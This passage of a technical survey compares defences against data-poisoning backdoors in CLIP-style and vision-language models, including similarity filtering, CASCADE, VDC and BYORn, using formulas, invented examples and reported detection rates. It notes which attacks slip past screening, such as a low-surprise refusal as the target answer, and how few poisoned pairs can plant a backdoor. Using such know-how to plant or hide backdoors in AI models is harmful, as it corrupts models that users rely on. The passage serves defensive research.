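The test data consisted of about 161,000 pairs of photographs and descriptions, plus 125 poisoned pairs that joined a sentence about sheep to a photograph of an aeroplane. The attack aimed to make image searches for sheep return aeroplanes, so the poisoned pairs had no visual trigger. Similarity scores centred on about 0.25 for clean pairs and 0.15 for poisoned ones. Without filtering, 93.6% of the sheep queries had an aeroplane among their first ten results. Filtering reduced this to 1.6%, below the 20.0% for a model trained only on clean data. Ordinary searches worked almost as well as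 before.

Yang and colleagues computed the scores with a different CLIP model from the one they were protecting. This is a sensible precaution, because a model already trained on the poisoned pairs is likely to miss them.

They suggest choosing the threshold by labelling a random sample of pairs by hand. But at their poisoning rate of 0.08%, a sample of 1,000 pairs would contain fewer than one poisoned pair on average. The sample would mostly show how clean pairs score, and the defender would still have to decide how many of them to discard.

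Many papers call this kind of score CLIPScore, after a measure that Hessel and colleagues developed to grade machine-written captions. For an image embedding $v$ and a caption embedding $c$, it is

$$\text{CLIPScore}(c,v)=2.5\times\max(\cos(c,v),\,0).$$

Hessel and colleagues chose the factor of 2.5 because the cosine similarities they observed ranged only from about 0 to 0.4. A similarity of 0.3 is therefore a good match, although the maximum is 1. Papers on backdoors often use the name CLIPScore for the plain cosine similarity. Both versions rank pairs with positive similarity in the same order and so give the same AUROC, but a threshold of 0.20 on the plain cosine similarity corresponds to 0.50 on the scaled score.

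Here are three invented pairs with plausible scores:

| Image and caption | Status | Cosine similarity | CLIPScore | Flagged below 0.20? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on a beach, "A dog runs along the beach" | Clean | 0.31 | 0.775 | No |
| Hillside village, "Summer 2014" | Clean | 0.14 | 0.350 | Yes |
| Deer with a small patch, "An image of cat" | Poisoned | 0.17 | 0.425 | Yes |

The village caption may be true, but it describes nothing visible in the image, while the false caption about the deer at least names an animal. A threshold of 0.15 would flag only the village caption, and any threshold high enough to flag the deer caption would flag both.

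### Why honest captions score low

Web captions are often much vaguer than the descriptions in Yang and colleagues' data. Nguyen, Gadre and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Multimodal Datasets with Image Captioning*, give "Italien - Ligurien" and "Image Not Found" as real examples. Even good captions score only moderately well. In the paper's experiments, captions that the BLIP2 model generated from the images had an average similarity of 0.251.

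Most such captions come from alt-text, the text that a web page supplies for people who can't see an image. Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, cite a survey of the home pages of a million popular websites, which found that 10.9% of images with alt-text had something uninformative, such as "blank". Site owners also write alt-text to attract search engines, so they have little reason to describe the picture.

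Conceptual Captions, a dataset used in many backdoor experiments, still contains poor captions after several rounds of filtering. Its makers replaced names with general terms. *Large-scale representation learning from visually grounded untranscribed speech* (2019) gives the example of a line about Justin Timberlake that became "pop artist performs at the festival in a city". If the photograph is a close-up of the singer, the festival and the city may not be visible. In a quality check of 4,000 of these captions, at least two of three raters judged 90.3% to be good.

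*ReCon* (2025), a paper on learning from badly matched data, puts the share of mismatched or weakly matched pairs in Conceptual Captions at about 3% to 20%. There would be 6 to 40 of these unpoisoned pairs for every poisoned one at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, and 300 to 2,000 at Carlini and Terzis's rate of 0.01%.

Some unpoisoned pairs don't match at all. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) found images in Conceptual Captions that consist only of a notice that the picture is no longer available, still paired with the original caption. An agreement check is right to flag these pairs, so a better scoring model wouldn't remove this part of the overlap between the scores of clean and poisoned pairs.

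In other cases the caption is fine, and a low score may mean only that CLIP handles the subject badly. Hessel and colleagues found that CLIPScore agreed less well with human judgement on news captions, which often need background knowledge, and on emotive captions like those on social media. Hong and colleagues audited CLIP filtering on a large web dataset and found that it excluded data relating to LGBTQ+ people, older women and non-Western countries at higher rates.

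A false caption can also score well. Hessel and colleagues compared true captions with versions containing one wrong noun phrase, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle". The true caption scored higher 87.2% of the time. A screener has a harder task, because it doesn't have the true caption and must instead compare the score with those of other images. Some swapped captions also happen to be correct. Yang and colleagues noticed that many of their photographs labelled as chairs, dining tables or potted plants also showed people, so a caption about a person would fit them.

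Builders of large datasets already use similarity scores to filter for quality. According to Hong and colleagues, LAION-400M kept pairs scoring above 0.3, and the English part of LAION-5B kept those above 0.28. DataComp, a benchmark for building training sets, kept the top 30% of its pairs. That cut-off was 0.281 with one CLIP model and 0.243 with a larger one, so a threshold set for one model should not be reused for another.

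These cut-offs are all higher than the 0.20 that Yang and colleagues used. Any poisoned pair that remains in such a dataset has already passed a stricter test, so scoring it again with the same model would add nothing. But a stricter cut-off does not always improve training. Ki and Chung (2026), in *InfCLIP*, sorted Conceptual Captions by similarity and trained models on successive tenths of it. Pairs from the middle of the range trained better models than the highest-scoring tenth, whose captions can be trivial or redundant.

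### A high AUROC with many false alarms

Because of this overlap, similarity scoring in Chen and colleagues' tests flagged 34.11% of clean pairs when set to catch every poisoned one, despite an AUROC of 0.9964 against the small patch. AUROC averages over all the poisoned pairs, while the share of clean pairs flagged at full detection depends on the poisoned pair that is hardest to detect.

For each poisoned pair $j$, let $f_j$ be the share of clean pairs that look more suspicious than it does. With $M$ poisoned pairs and no tied scores,

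$$\text{AUROC}=1-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}f_j,\qquad \text{false positive rate at full detection}=\max_j f_j.$$

The published AUROC of 0.9964 means that $f_j$, the share of clean pairs that look more suspicious than poisoned pair $j$, averages 0.36%. That average could hide a few poisoned pairs that are much harder to detect. For example, if there were 15,000 poisoned pairs, $f_j$ could be 0.1% for 14,850 of them and average 26% for the other 150, with a maximum of 34.11%. The overall average would still be 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 26%, or about 0.36%. To catch every poisoned pair, a screener would also have to flag more than a third of the clean pairs.

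The real scores may be distributed differently, but at most about 1% of the poisoned pairs can be as hard to detect as the hardest one, because a larger share would lower the AUROC below 0.9964.

AUROC also poorly predicts how many clean pairs must be flagged to catch every poisoned one. The periodic-signal attack had an AUROC of 0.9965, slightly higher than the patch attack's, but full detection required flagging 51.60% of the clean pairs. Across nine attacks, similarity scoring averaged an AUROC of 0.9614 and a false positive rate of 45.84% at full detection.

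### Comparing the caption with one generated from the image

Chen and colleagues designed a detector, CASCADE, for the pairs in the overlap. Its coarse stage separates the clear cases from the doubtful ones, and its fine stage examines the doubtful ones again.

The coarse stage asks how well the caption fits compared with a text made for that particular image. CLIP's encoders produce the image embedding $x^e$ and the caption embedding $t^e$. A small network $G$, taken from the captioning model ClipCap, then converts the image embedding into a generated text embedding, $\hat t^e=G(x^e)$. This stands for a description of the picture, although CASCADE doesn't need to write the description out in words. The score is the consistency gap

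$$\Delta=\left|\cos(x^e,\hat t^e)-\cos(x^e,t^e)\right|.$$

The generated embedding should fit the image whether or not the pair is poisoned. A true and specific caption should fit about as well and leave a small gap, while a false one should leave a large gap. Adding a blurred photograph to the invented pairs shows what this changes:

| Image and caption | Similarity to given caption | Similarity to generated text | Gap |
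|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on a beach, "A dog runs along the beach" | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Blurred street at night, "A street at night" | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| Hillside village, "Summer 2014" | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| Deer with a small patch, "An image of cat" | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.12 |

The blurred photograph and the poisoned deer image have the same similarity to their captions, so relevance filtering would treat them alike. The gap separates them because no text fits the blurred photograph very well. The gap doesn't help with the village image, because a captioning model could supply a much better caption than the one it has.

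### Sorting the pairs into three groups

CASCADE next looks at how the gaps are distributed over the whole dataset. It fits a Gaussian mixture, which describes the distribution as a sum of overlapping bell curves:

$$p(\Delta)=\sum_{i=1}^{K}\phi_i\,\mathcal N(\Delta\mid\mu_i,\sigma_i^2).$$

Each curve has a mean $\mu_i$, a spread $\sigma_i$ and a weight $\phi_i$. Chen and colleagues use three curves ($K=3$). The AUROC was only 0.6 to 0.8 with a single curve, and it gradually declined with more than three.

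The curve with the lowest mean should consist mostly of clean pairs. For each pair, CASCADE calculates the probability that its gap belongs to this curve, written $i^*$:

$$r_{i^*}(\Delta)=\frac{\phi_{i^*}\,\mathcal N(\Delta\mid\mu_{i^*},\sigma_{i^*}^2)}{\sum_{l=1}^{K}\phi_l\,\mathcal N(\Delta\mid\mu_l,\sigma_l^2)}.$$

If this probability is above 0.8, CASCADE accepts the pair as clean. Suppose that at a gap of 0.04 the three weighted curves have heights of 9, 1.5 and 0.3. The probability is 9/10.8, or 0.83, so CASCADE accepts the pair. At a gap of 0.07 the heights might be 4, 3 and 1. The probability is then 4/8, or 0.5, and the pair stays undecided.

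At the other extreme, CASCADE treats the 100 pairs with the largest gaps as suspected poison. Everything else is undecided and goes to the fine stage. The coarse stage clears only a limited number of clean pairs, and a model trained on those alone had a clean accuracy of 30.15% on ImageNet, about half the normal figure.

### Comparing suspicious captions with one another

The fine stage ignores the images. It relies on the fact that poisoned captions in these attacks resemble one another, because the attacker fills a limited set of sentence templates with the same target word. The captions of the 100 suspected pairs become a reference set, and CASCADE measures how far each undecided caption $t$ is from a reference set $S$:

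$$A(t;S)=1-\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{t'\in S}\cos(t^e,t'^e).$$

This is called a nonconformity score. It is low for a caption much like the suspected ones and high for an unrelated caption.

To decide how high is high enough, CASCADE uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that compares a new score with the scores of known examples. Each reference caption gets a score $\alpha_i$ by comparison with the other 99. With $q$ reference captions and a score of $\alpha_{q+1}$ for the undecided caption, the conformal p-value is

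$$p=\frac{1+\#\{i\le q:\alpha_i\ge\alpha_{q+1}\}}{q+1}.$$

CASCADE's null hypothesis is that the pair is poisoned. A small p-value means the caption would be unusual among poisoned ones, so CASCADE accepts the pair as clean if $p$ is at most a chosen threshold $\epsilon$ and flags it otherwise.

Take "Summer 2014", and suppose that its average similarity to the 100 reference captions is 0.40. Its nonconformity score is 0.60. If three reference captions have scores of 0.60 or more, then

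$$p=\frac{1+3}{100+1}\approx 0.040.$$

At a level of 0.05, CASCADE accepts the village pair as clean, although its similarity and gap both looked bad. The deer's caption, "An image of cat", might score only 0.15. If 57 reference captions score at least that high, its p-value is 58/101, or 0.57, and CASCADE flags it.

CASCADE uses mismatch to find the first suspects and then repetition to find the rest, so its results don't show how well mismatch alone would detect poisoned pairs. The fine stage may also wrongly flag clean pairs about the target. If the target is "cat", a clean caption that mentions a cat but poorly matches its image would resemble the poisoned captions, because they mention cats too.

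### What the guarantee covers

Chen and colleagues prove that the fine stage accepts a poisoned pair with probability at most $\epsilon$. The proof assumes exchangeability, meaning that swapping the poisoned pair with any reference pair would not change the joint distribution of their scores. The poisoned pair's score is then equally likely to have any of the 101 ranks. At $\epsilon=0.05$, the stage accepts the pair only if its score has one of the five highest ranks, which happens with probability 5/101, or 4.95%.

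The 4.95% limit applies to missed poison, not false alarms. If all 15,000 poisoned pairs in a dataset of 3 million reached the fine stage, it would allow about 740 of them through on average. The number of reference captions also limits how strict the test can be. With 100, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, so any level below about 1% would flag every undecided pair. To keep the average number of missed pairs below 75, which can be enough for a backdoor, a defender would need a level under 0.5% and at least 200 reference captions.

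Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is only approximately true. CASCADE picks the reference pairs because their gaps are the largest, but the poisoned pairs it has to test have smaller gaps. If the captions in the two groups also differ systematically, the limit no longer holds.

Clean pairs can also get into the reference set, which mainly adds false alarms. Chen and colleagues report the set's makeup for eight attacks, and between 92% and 98% of the 100 reference pairs were really poisoned. At 92%, the set would contain eight clean captions, probably all with high nonconformity scores. Another clean caption that scored just below those eight would get a p-value of at least 9/101, or 0.089, and stay flagged at the 5% level.

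Clean pairs in the reference set degrade the ranking of pairs less than they degrade the p-values. When Chen and colleagues replaced part of a 50-pair reference set with clean pairs, the AUROC for the patch attack was still 0.9995 with 40% of the set clean and 0.9217 with 80% clean.

The guarantee also doesn't cover poisoned pairs that the coarse stage has already accepted, because the fine stage never checks them. Some evidently do get accepted, since the BadCLIP attack still worked 89.27% of the time when Chen and colleagues trained a model only on the pairs that the coarse stage had accepted. With both stages, it worked 0.26% of the time. This drop is hard to explain, because the published algorithm only adds pairs to the accepted set. The added clean pairs may have weakened the backdoor, but the experiment doesn't test that.

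### Detection results over nine attacks

On Conceptual Captions with 0.5% of pairs poisoned, CASCADE had a higher average AUROC than similarity scoring, and it flagged far fewer clean pairs when the threshold was set to catch every poisoned pair.

| | Similarity scoring | CASCADE |
|---|---|---|
| Average AUROC | 0.9614 | 0.9867 |
| Average share of clean pairs flagged at full detection | 45.84% | 5.79% |
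| Lowest share for any attack | 29.11% | 3.20% |
| Highest share for any attack | 64.77% | 15.44% |

CASCADE wrongly flagged an average of 5.79% of clean pairs across the nine attacks, but two attacks raised that average. It flagged 15.44% for BadCLIP and 11.51% for a label-consistent attack. For the other seven, it flagged between 3.20% and 4.05%, with an AUROC of 0.9999. In a dataset of 3 million pairs, the lowest and highest rates would mean about 96,000 and 461,000 wrongly flagged pairs. Attacks designed against CASCADE also lowered its scores somewhat.

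Full detection is useful for comparing detectors, but a screener can't aim for it directly because, unlike the researchers, they don't know which pairs are poisoned and can't tell when they have caught the last one. In a separate test of five attacks at the same poisoning rate, the researchers report that CASCADE caught 98.23% to 100% of poisoned pairs, while similarity scoring caught 88.14% to 93.56%. Even a 98.23% catch rate would leave about 265 of 15,000 poisoned pairs in the data.

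The results were similar in several other settings. With "volcano" as the target instead of "banana", the AUROC was at least 0.993 for each of six attacks. With two or three targets at once, which could have split the reference set, it was at least 0.982. It was slightly lower on three other datasets, ranging from 0.9554 to 0.9921. Detection on Conceptual Captions added only 12 minutes to training.

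The comparison with rival detectors is less certain. In the same tests, an outlier detector from Huang and colleagues flagged an average of 7.85% of clean pairs when set to catch every poisoned pair. On the patch attack it flagged 2.06%, which was better than CASCADE. But its published AUROC for that attack is 0.9527, and a detector that catches every poisoned pair while flagging 2.06% of clean ones must have an AUROC of at least 0.9794. The figures for the blended-picture attack conflict in the same way, so at least some of the results for this detector are wrong.

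CASCADE may need a new version of its text-embedding network to handle a dataset with captions in several languages. Chen and colleagues add that the method can't be applied directly to a model that keeps learning from new data, or to images that arrive once the model is in use.

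## Asking a multimodal model whether the label or answer fits

A similarity score is a single number, so it gives a defender little idea of what is wrong with a low-scoring image-text pair. A vision-language model can answer questions about the image, so the defender can use one to check the text point by point. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used this idea to build the Versatile Data Cleanser (*VDC*), a method for screening labelled images.

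### Questions written from the label

VDC first uses ChatGPT (GPT-3.5-turbo) to write several yes-or-no questions for each label, without using the image. The questions are all worded so that the answer is "yes" if the label is correct. VDC also adds two general requests from a fixed list, such as asking for a brief description of the image.

A vision-language model called InstructBLIP then looks at the image and answers everything. To mark the yes-or-no answers, VDC simply searches them for the word "yes" or "no". For the descriptions, ChatGPT judges whether the description and the label refer to the same object. The score is

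$$s=\frac{\text{number of answers that fit the label}}{\text{number of questions}},$$

and VDC flags the image if $s$ is below 0.5.

Zhu and colleagues list the six questions that ChatGPT wrote for the label "flamingo". The table below gives shortened versions of these questions, with invented answers for four images labelled "flamingo". The images of a deer and a heron are poisoned and carry a small patch, while those of an adult flamingo and a flamingo chick are clean.

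| Question | Adult flamingo | Deer | Heron | Flamingo chick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this a flamingo? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Does it live in wetlands? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Has it a long, curved neck? | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Is it tall, with long legs? | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Is its kind famous for pink feathers? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Is its kind famous for standing on one leg? | Yes | No | Yes | No |
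| Does the first description fit the label? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Does the second description fit the label? | Yes | No | No | No |
| **Score** | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| **Flagged?** | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The heron passes because it shares enough features with flamingos to score exactly 0.5, which is not below the threshold. The chick's label is correct, but the questions describe an adult, and chicks are grey and short-necked.

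Asking several questions protects against occasional wrong answers. If each of the eight answers had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, VDC would flag a correctly labelled image only about 0.04% of the time. In the experiments with eight questions, it flagged 1.55% of clean images. One likely reason is that the errors are not independent. InstructBLIP can't reliably answer whether a bird lives in wetlands unless it recognises the bird, so failing to recognise it can make most of the answers wrong.

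### The 2023 experiments

Zhu and colleagues tested VDC on three image-classification datasets. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 tiny training images in ten classes, ImageNet-100 has 100 randomly chosen ImageNet classes with 500 images each, and ImageNet-Dog has ten dog breeds with 800 images each. Each poisoned image had one of six triggers: a patch, a blended picture, a periodic signal, a warp, sample-specific noise, or an Apple-logo-shaped pattern (TrojanNN). Every poisoned image also had a false label, so all the poisons were mismatched.

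For comparison, they also used CLIP to measure each image's similarity to the caption "a photo of" followed by the label, and flagged images that scored below 0.20, the cut-off that Yang and colleagues used. The table shows averages over the six triggers.

| Dataset | Poisoning rate | Poison caught, CLIP | Clean flagged, CLIP | Poison caught, VDC | Clean flagged, VDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 9% | 40.5% | 1.98% | 99.91% | 2.75% |
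| CIFAR-10 | 0.9% | 41.4% | 2.83% | 99.85% | 2.72% |
| ImageNet-100 | 9.9% | 78.5% | 1.84% | 99.94% | 1.55% |
| ImageNet-100 | 0.99% | 78.9% | 1.75% | 99.90% | 1.55% |
| ImageNet-Dog | 9% | 8.4% | 3.23% | 98.68% | 4.12% |

The two methods flagged similar shares of clean images, so a lenient threshold for CLIP doesn't fully explain the large difference in how much poison they caught. The difference is greatest for the dogs. A photograph of a beagle is probably fairly similar to the caption "a photo of a Chihuahua", because both involve a small dog. For this dataset, Zhu and colleagues told ChatGPT to write questions that distinguish the breeds.

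Removing the flagged images also removed most of the backdoor. At the 9% poisoning rate on CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate fell from 98.00% for classifiers trained on all the data to 1.63% for those trained after screening with VDC. Clean accuracy was about the same.

VDC judges each image separately, so the shares of poisoned and clean images it flags barely change with the trigger or the poisoning rate. But when fewer images are poisoned, a larger share of the flagged images is clean. With 0.9% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, VDC would flag about 449 of the 450 poisoned images and about 1,350 clean ones, so three in four flagged images would be clean. Even this poisoning rate is 90 times the 0.01% that Carlini and Terzis used against CLIP.

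Most rival detectors' performance varied much more with the type of trigger than VDC's did, because they look for traces of the trigger or for its effect on a trained model. One of them, confusion training, raised fewer false alarms than VDC on CIFAR-10, flagging 0.48% of clean images while catching 97.94% of poisoned ones. But it needed a trusted clean sample equal to 4% of the data, and on ImageNet-100 it caught none of the warped images. VDC doesn't need to detect the warp, because it checks whether the label fits the object in the image, and the object is still recognisable after warping.

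### Why the detection rates may be too high

Zhu and colleagues targeted the first class in the dataset in every attack they tested. Their detection rate on poisoned samples therefore measures how well the questions for one label rule out images of other things. The rate may be lower for a label that has poor questions or resembles many other classes.

VDC's tests on ordinary labelling errors give some idea of the difference, because these errors involved all the classes. In each dataset, 40% of the images were mislabelled. On ImageNet-100, VDC caught 94.79% of the errors when the wrong labels were random, and 92.34% when each wrong label was the next class in the list. A miss rate of about 5% would leave roughly 260 of the 4,950 poisoned images in the larger ImageNet-100 attack, compared with about three at the published rate. A screener who doesn't know the target should allow for the higher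 number.

VDC's false alarm rate also varied between tests. It flagged 4.12% of correctly labelled dog images in the poisoning tests but 7.90% in the tests with labelling errors. VDC judges each image independently of the others in the dataset, so these rates should have been nearly equal. A different set of questions may explain the gap, but the experiments don't establish this.

When a dataset had both 9% poison and 10% honest errors, VDC caught 99.41% of the bad images. VDC can't tell poison from honest errors, so a flag is a reason to check an image but isn't evidence of an attack. The combined test also understates how well some other detectors find poison. SCAn, a statistical detector designed only for poison, caught 95.46% of the poison when there were no honest errors, but only 46.29% of the bad images in the combined test. Poison made up only 47% of those images, so a detector that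 caught all of it and none of the honest errors would score 47%. Models trained after screening with SCAn had an average attack success rate of 4.26%, not much higher than the 2.03% for VDC.

These results are from 2023, and current models are much better at answering questions about images. VDC did not depend entirely on InstructBLIP. With Otter instead, it still caught more than 96% of the poisoned samples for every trigger on CIFAR-10. Asking more questions improved detection, and using only general or only label-specific questions made it worse.

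VDC is unsuitable for detecting clean-label attacks because it needs a false label. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which is the main one, and better models can't remove it. The same problem arises with BadCLIP++, whose poisoned captions fit their images.

### How probable is the answer?

VDC can reuse its questions because a classification dataset has a short list of labels. But the data for fine-tuning a vision-language model contain free-form answers, and almost every one may be different. *BYORn* (Sabolić et al., ICML 2026) instead uses a pretrained model to find answers that are implausible given the image and the question.

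A standard measure of how unlikely a model finds an answer is the average negative log-likelihood. For an answer with tokens $x_1,\dots,x_L$ it is

$$\text{NLL}=-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log p(x_i\mid \text{image},\ \text{question},\ x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}).$$

The score for an answer already in the dataset is LLaVA's training loss divided by the number of tokens. A score of 0 would mean that the model gave every token a probability of 1, and higher scores mean a less likely answer.

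Take the picture of two dogs with a patch in the corner and the question of how many dogs there are. With invented probabilities, and the full stop counted as a token, two possible answers score as follows:

| Answer | Probability of each token | Negative logarithms | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Two dogs." | 0.60, 0.50, 0.80 | 0.51, 0.69, 0.22 | 0.48 |
| "A wallet." | 0.02, 0.001, 0.70 | 3.91, 6.91, 0.36 | 3.73 |

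Any threshold between these averages would separate the two answers. The full stop after "wallet" is quite likely, because the model predicts it from the words already in the answer.

Dividing by the length is necessary because longer answers have more tokens to add up. An accurate description of 40 tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, has a total of 27.7, far above the 11.2 for "A wallet." Its average is only 0.69 per token.

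But averaging can also hide an unlikely first token. Suppose the attacker's answer is a stock refusal of nine tokens. The first might have a probability of one in a thousand, since nothing about two dogs calls for a refusal. The rest are predictable once the refusal has begun, and might each have a probability of 0.9. The average negative log-probability is then (6.91 + 8 × 0.105)/9, or 0.86, which is lower than for many honest answers. A screener who uses only the average could miss this refusal. Checking the least likely tokens as well helps, but it causes more false alarms, because names and numbers in honest answers can also be hard to predict.

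A high likelihood can be suspicious in other settings. *Who Taught the Lie?* (2025) studies systems that look up documents before answering a question, where an attacker may have planted false documents. One of its measures is the average log-probability of the user's question given a document. Planted documents score high because the attacker optimised them for that question, while irrelevant honest documents score low. By contrast, an attacker who makes a model answer "A wallet." for every picture with a patch chooses that answer regardless of what the picture shows, so the answer will usually be improbable given the picture.

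### Replacing the suspicious answer

When BYORn (Bootstrap Your Own Responses) finds a suspicious answer, it keeps the image and question but has the model generate a new answer to train on instead. In the dog example, "Two dogs." might replace "A wallet." The picture with the patch now has an ordinary answer, so it no longer trains the model to connect the patch with wallets, and even provides a little evidence against that connection. BYORn makes these replacements during fine-tuning, so it doesn't need a separate round of cleaning.

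Sabolić and colleagues also justify BYORn theoretically. Ideally, training would reduce the population risk, which is the model's average loss over all the clean examples that the task could produce. Nobody can calculate this from a limited dataset that is partly poisoned. Instead, each training step in BYORn follows the gradient that lowers an estimate of an upper bound on the population risk, meaning a value that the risk can't exceed.

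This justification concerns performance on clean data. It does not by itself limit the attack success rate, because a backdoored model can also have a low loss on clean examples, which contain no trigger. The evidence that BYORn stops backdoors therefore has to come from experiments, where it consistently made models more resistant to backdoor attacks and preserved their performance on ordinary tasks. Sabolić and colleagues report a better trade-off between the two than earlier defences achieved. BYORn also remained effective against attacks designed to get around it.

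The ordinary tasks included captioning photographs, describing the differences between two images, and answering science questions from the ScienceQA dataset. The model's accuracy on ScienceQA was 88.9%, but this figure does not measure how often a trigger still worked.

### What the judging model has to provide

VDC needs only written answers from its models, so a defender can use a commercial service. Likelihood scoring needs the probability of each token in an answer that the model did not write. Many commercial services don't provide this, so a defender will usually need a model with public weights. This is a minor obstacle for a defender who already plans to fine-tune such a model.

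With either method, the judging model should not already have the backdoor. A backdoored model could give "A wallet." a high probability when the patch appears, or answer VDC's questions as if the picture showed a wallet. A poisoned pretrained model used for likelihood scoring can therefore give high scores to the data that strengthen its backdoor. Using an unrelated model as the judge makes this less likely, and Yang and colleagues scored captions with a separate CLIP for the same reason.

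The methods also need very different amounts of computation. For ImageNet-100, ChatGPT has to write 600 questions once, InstructBLIP has to generate 400,000 answers (eight for each of 50,000 images), and ChatGPT then has to evaluate 100,000 descriptions. With likelihood scoring, a model can process a whole existing answer in one pass because it doesn't have to generate the tokens one after another. Scoring each example once in a fine-tuning set of 20,000, about the size of the one in *BackdoorVLM*, would take 20,000 passes. BYORn also has to generate replacement answers. If it replaced 5% of the answers in this set, it would generate 1,000 per round.

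VDC would need far more computation for web captions than for class labels, because nearly every caption would need its own questions. With six specific questions and two general ones for each of 3 million pairs, ChatGPT would have to write 18 million questions and judge 6 million descriptions, and the vision-language model would have to give 24 million answers. Those answers alone would take almost three days at 100 a second, compared with about half a day for CLIP scoring. A defender could reduce the computation by using VDC only for pairs that a faster check leaves undecided, as CASCADE sends only some pairs to its fine stage.

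### Honest answers that look wrong

A yes-or-no question tests whether a model accepts an answer, while likelihood measures how predictable the answer was. Suppose a picture shows a man at a bus stop, the question asks what he might be thinking about, and the dataset's answer is "His sister's wedding." This answer is reasonable, but its probability is tiny because thousands of others would do as well. A model would probably still answer yes if asked whether the man could be thinking about a wedding. Likelihood scoring will therefore tend to flag clean answers to open questions more often than clean answers to "How many dogs are there?" Unusual wording also lowers the probability of a good answer.

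With VDC, false flags are more likely to come from examples that are unusual for their class, such as the flamingo chick. For "pomegranate", one of ChatGPT's questions is about the red seeds inside, which aren't visible in an uncut fruit. One such question has little effect, but VDC flags a picture that differs from the typical example in five of eight respects.

Neither approach can make up for knowledge the judging model lacks. A photograph of a small village may come with the correct answer that a certain poet was born there. A model that has never encountered this fact will probably give the poet's name a low probability, and if asked directly whether the answer fits, it would be guessing. A chest X-ray showing a small area of collapsed lung is similarly difficult for a model trained mostly on everyday photographs.

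These examples are often the reason for fine-tuning. If a hospital wants a model to recognise collapsed lungs, the most useful examples are those the pretrained model gets wrong, which are also those it rates as implausible. Deleting such an example loses information. Replacing its answer can be worse, because the new answer comes from a model that is unreliable on the subject. If the new answer for a collapsed lung is "The lungs appear normal", fine-tuning will reinforce the mistake that the hospital wanted to correct.

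BYORn preserved performance mostly on general tasks, which is weak evidence that it would do so on a specialist dataset like this one. Before screening the whole collection, a defender can run the check on a few hundred examples from a trusted specialist to measure how often it flags correct answers. If it flags 150 out of 500 correct X-ray answers, its false positive rate on this material is about 30%, and a specialist should review the flagged answers before anyone deletes or replaces them.

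## Deleting, down-weighting or re-pairing suspicious data

The simplest way to handle pairs that a check flags as suspicious is to delete them. A defender can also keep them and change how the model learns from them, as BYORn does when it replaces an implausible answer. The choice depends largely on how often the check is wrong.

### What deletion removes

Take a dataset of 500,000 pairs with 1,500 poisoned ones, the numbers that Liang and colleagues used. The poisoning rate is 0.3%, and 498,500 pairs are clean. To catch every small-patch pair in the tests by Chen and colleagues, similarity scoring had to flag 34.11% of clean pairs and CASCADE 3.54%. If these rates, measured with 0.5% of the data poisoned, also hold at 0.3%, the results are:

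| | Similarity scoring | CASCADE |
|---|---|---|
| Clean pairs deleted | about 170,000 | about 17,600 |
| Clean pairs left | about 328,500 | about 480,900 |
| Share of flagged pairs that are poisoned | 0.9% | 7.8% |
| Time to check all flagged pairs by hand, at 30 seconds each | about 1,430 hours | about 160 hours |

For a poisoning rate $p$, a true positive rate $T$ and a false positive rate $F$, the share of flagged pairs that are poisoned is

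$$\frac{pT}{pT+(1-p)F}.$$

At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, CASCADE's 7.8% would fall to 0.28%, but the number of clean pairs deleted would hardly change.

A defender can keep more clean pairs by relaxing the threshold, but some poison will then stay in the data. In a separate test at a poisoning rate of 0.3%, similarity scoring caught 93.88% of the patch pairs and CASCADE caught 99.45%. At those rates, similarity scoring would leave about 92 poisoned pairs in the example dataset, and CASCADE about 8. Since 75 poisoned pairs can be enough to plant a backdoor, the 92 are a real danger, while 8 are much less likely to plant one.

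### What strict filtering did to a model

Losing a third of the clean pairs is not extreme for a web dataset, since DataComp kept only the top 30% when filtering for quality alone. But which pairs are removed also matters, and CASCADE's coarse stage shows how badly strict filtering can turn out.

| Training data | Clean accuracy on ImageNet | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clean data only | 59.69% | – |
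| Poisoned data, no defence | 58.90% | 80.37% |
| Pairs accepted by the coarse stage | 30.15% | 14.00% |
| Pairs accepted by both stages | 58.17% | 0.12% |

BadCLIP and the label-consistent attack both survived the coarse stage, and the label-consistent attack still worked 36.72% of the time. The fine stage recovered almost all the accuracy by returning clean pairs to the training set.

The 59.69% for clean training is exactly the accuracy that Liang and colleagues give for a clean CLIP pretrained on about 400 million pairs. Chen and colleagues' models therefore almost certainly started from the same pretrained CLIP, which would have scored about 59.69% with no further training. This makes it doubtful that the 30.15% comes from having too little data to learn from. Training on the accepted pairs made the model much worse than leaving it alone, perhaps because the pairs were too few or too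 much alike. A defender should measure accuracy after training on filtered data, because the number of deleted pairs doesn't predict it.

Results on ImageNet alone may also understate the loss of accuracy. On six other image collections, the original CLIP averaged 72.0% accuracy and the model trained with CASCADE averaged 66.1%. Some of this loss may come from the fine-tuning rather than the filtering.

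### Filtering without a clean model

The detection rates above come from scoring with a CLIP model that the attacker hasn't touched. Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2023), in *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, tested scoring without one. (They are a different group from the Yang and colleagues who proposed relevance filtering.) They trained CLIP from scratch on a million pairs from Conceptual Captions and used that same model to score the data after one epoch (one pass through the dataset). They even set the threshold knowing which pairs were poisoned. The attack was targeted poisoning, which has no trigger.

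| Poisoning rate | Clean pairs lost to catch 75% of the poison | Clean pairs lost to catch 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005% | 15.7% | 38.1% |
| 0.01% | 44.3% | 87.7% |
| 0.1% | 98.3% | 99.55% |
| 0.5% | 95.8% | 97.1% |

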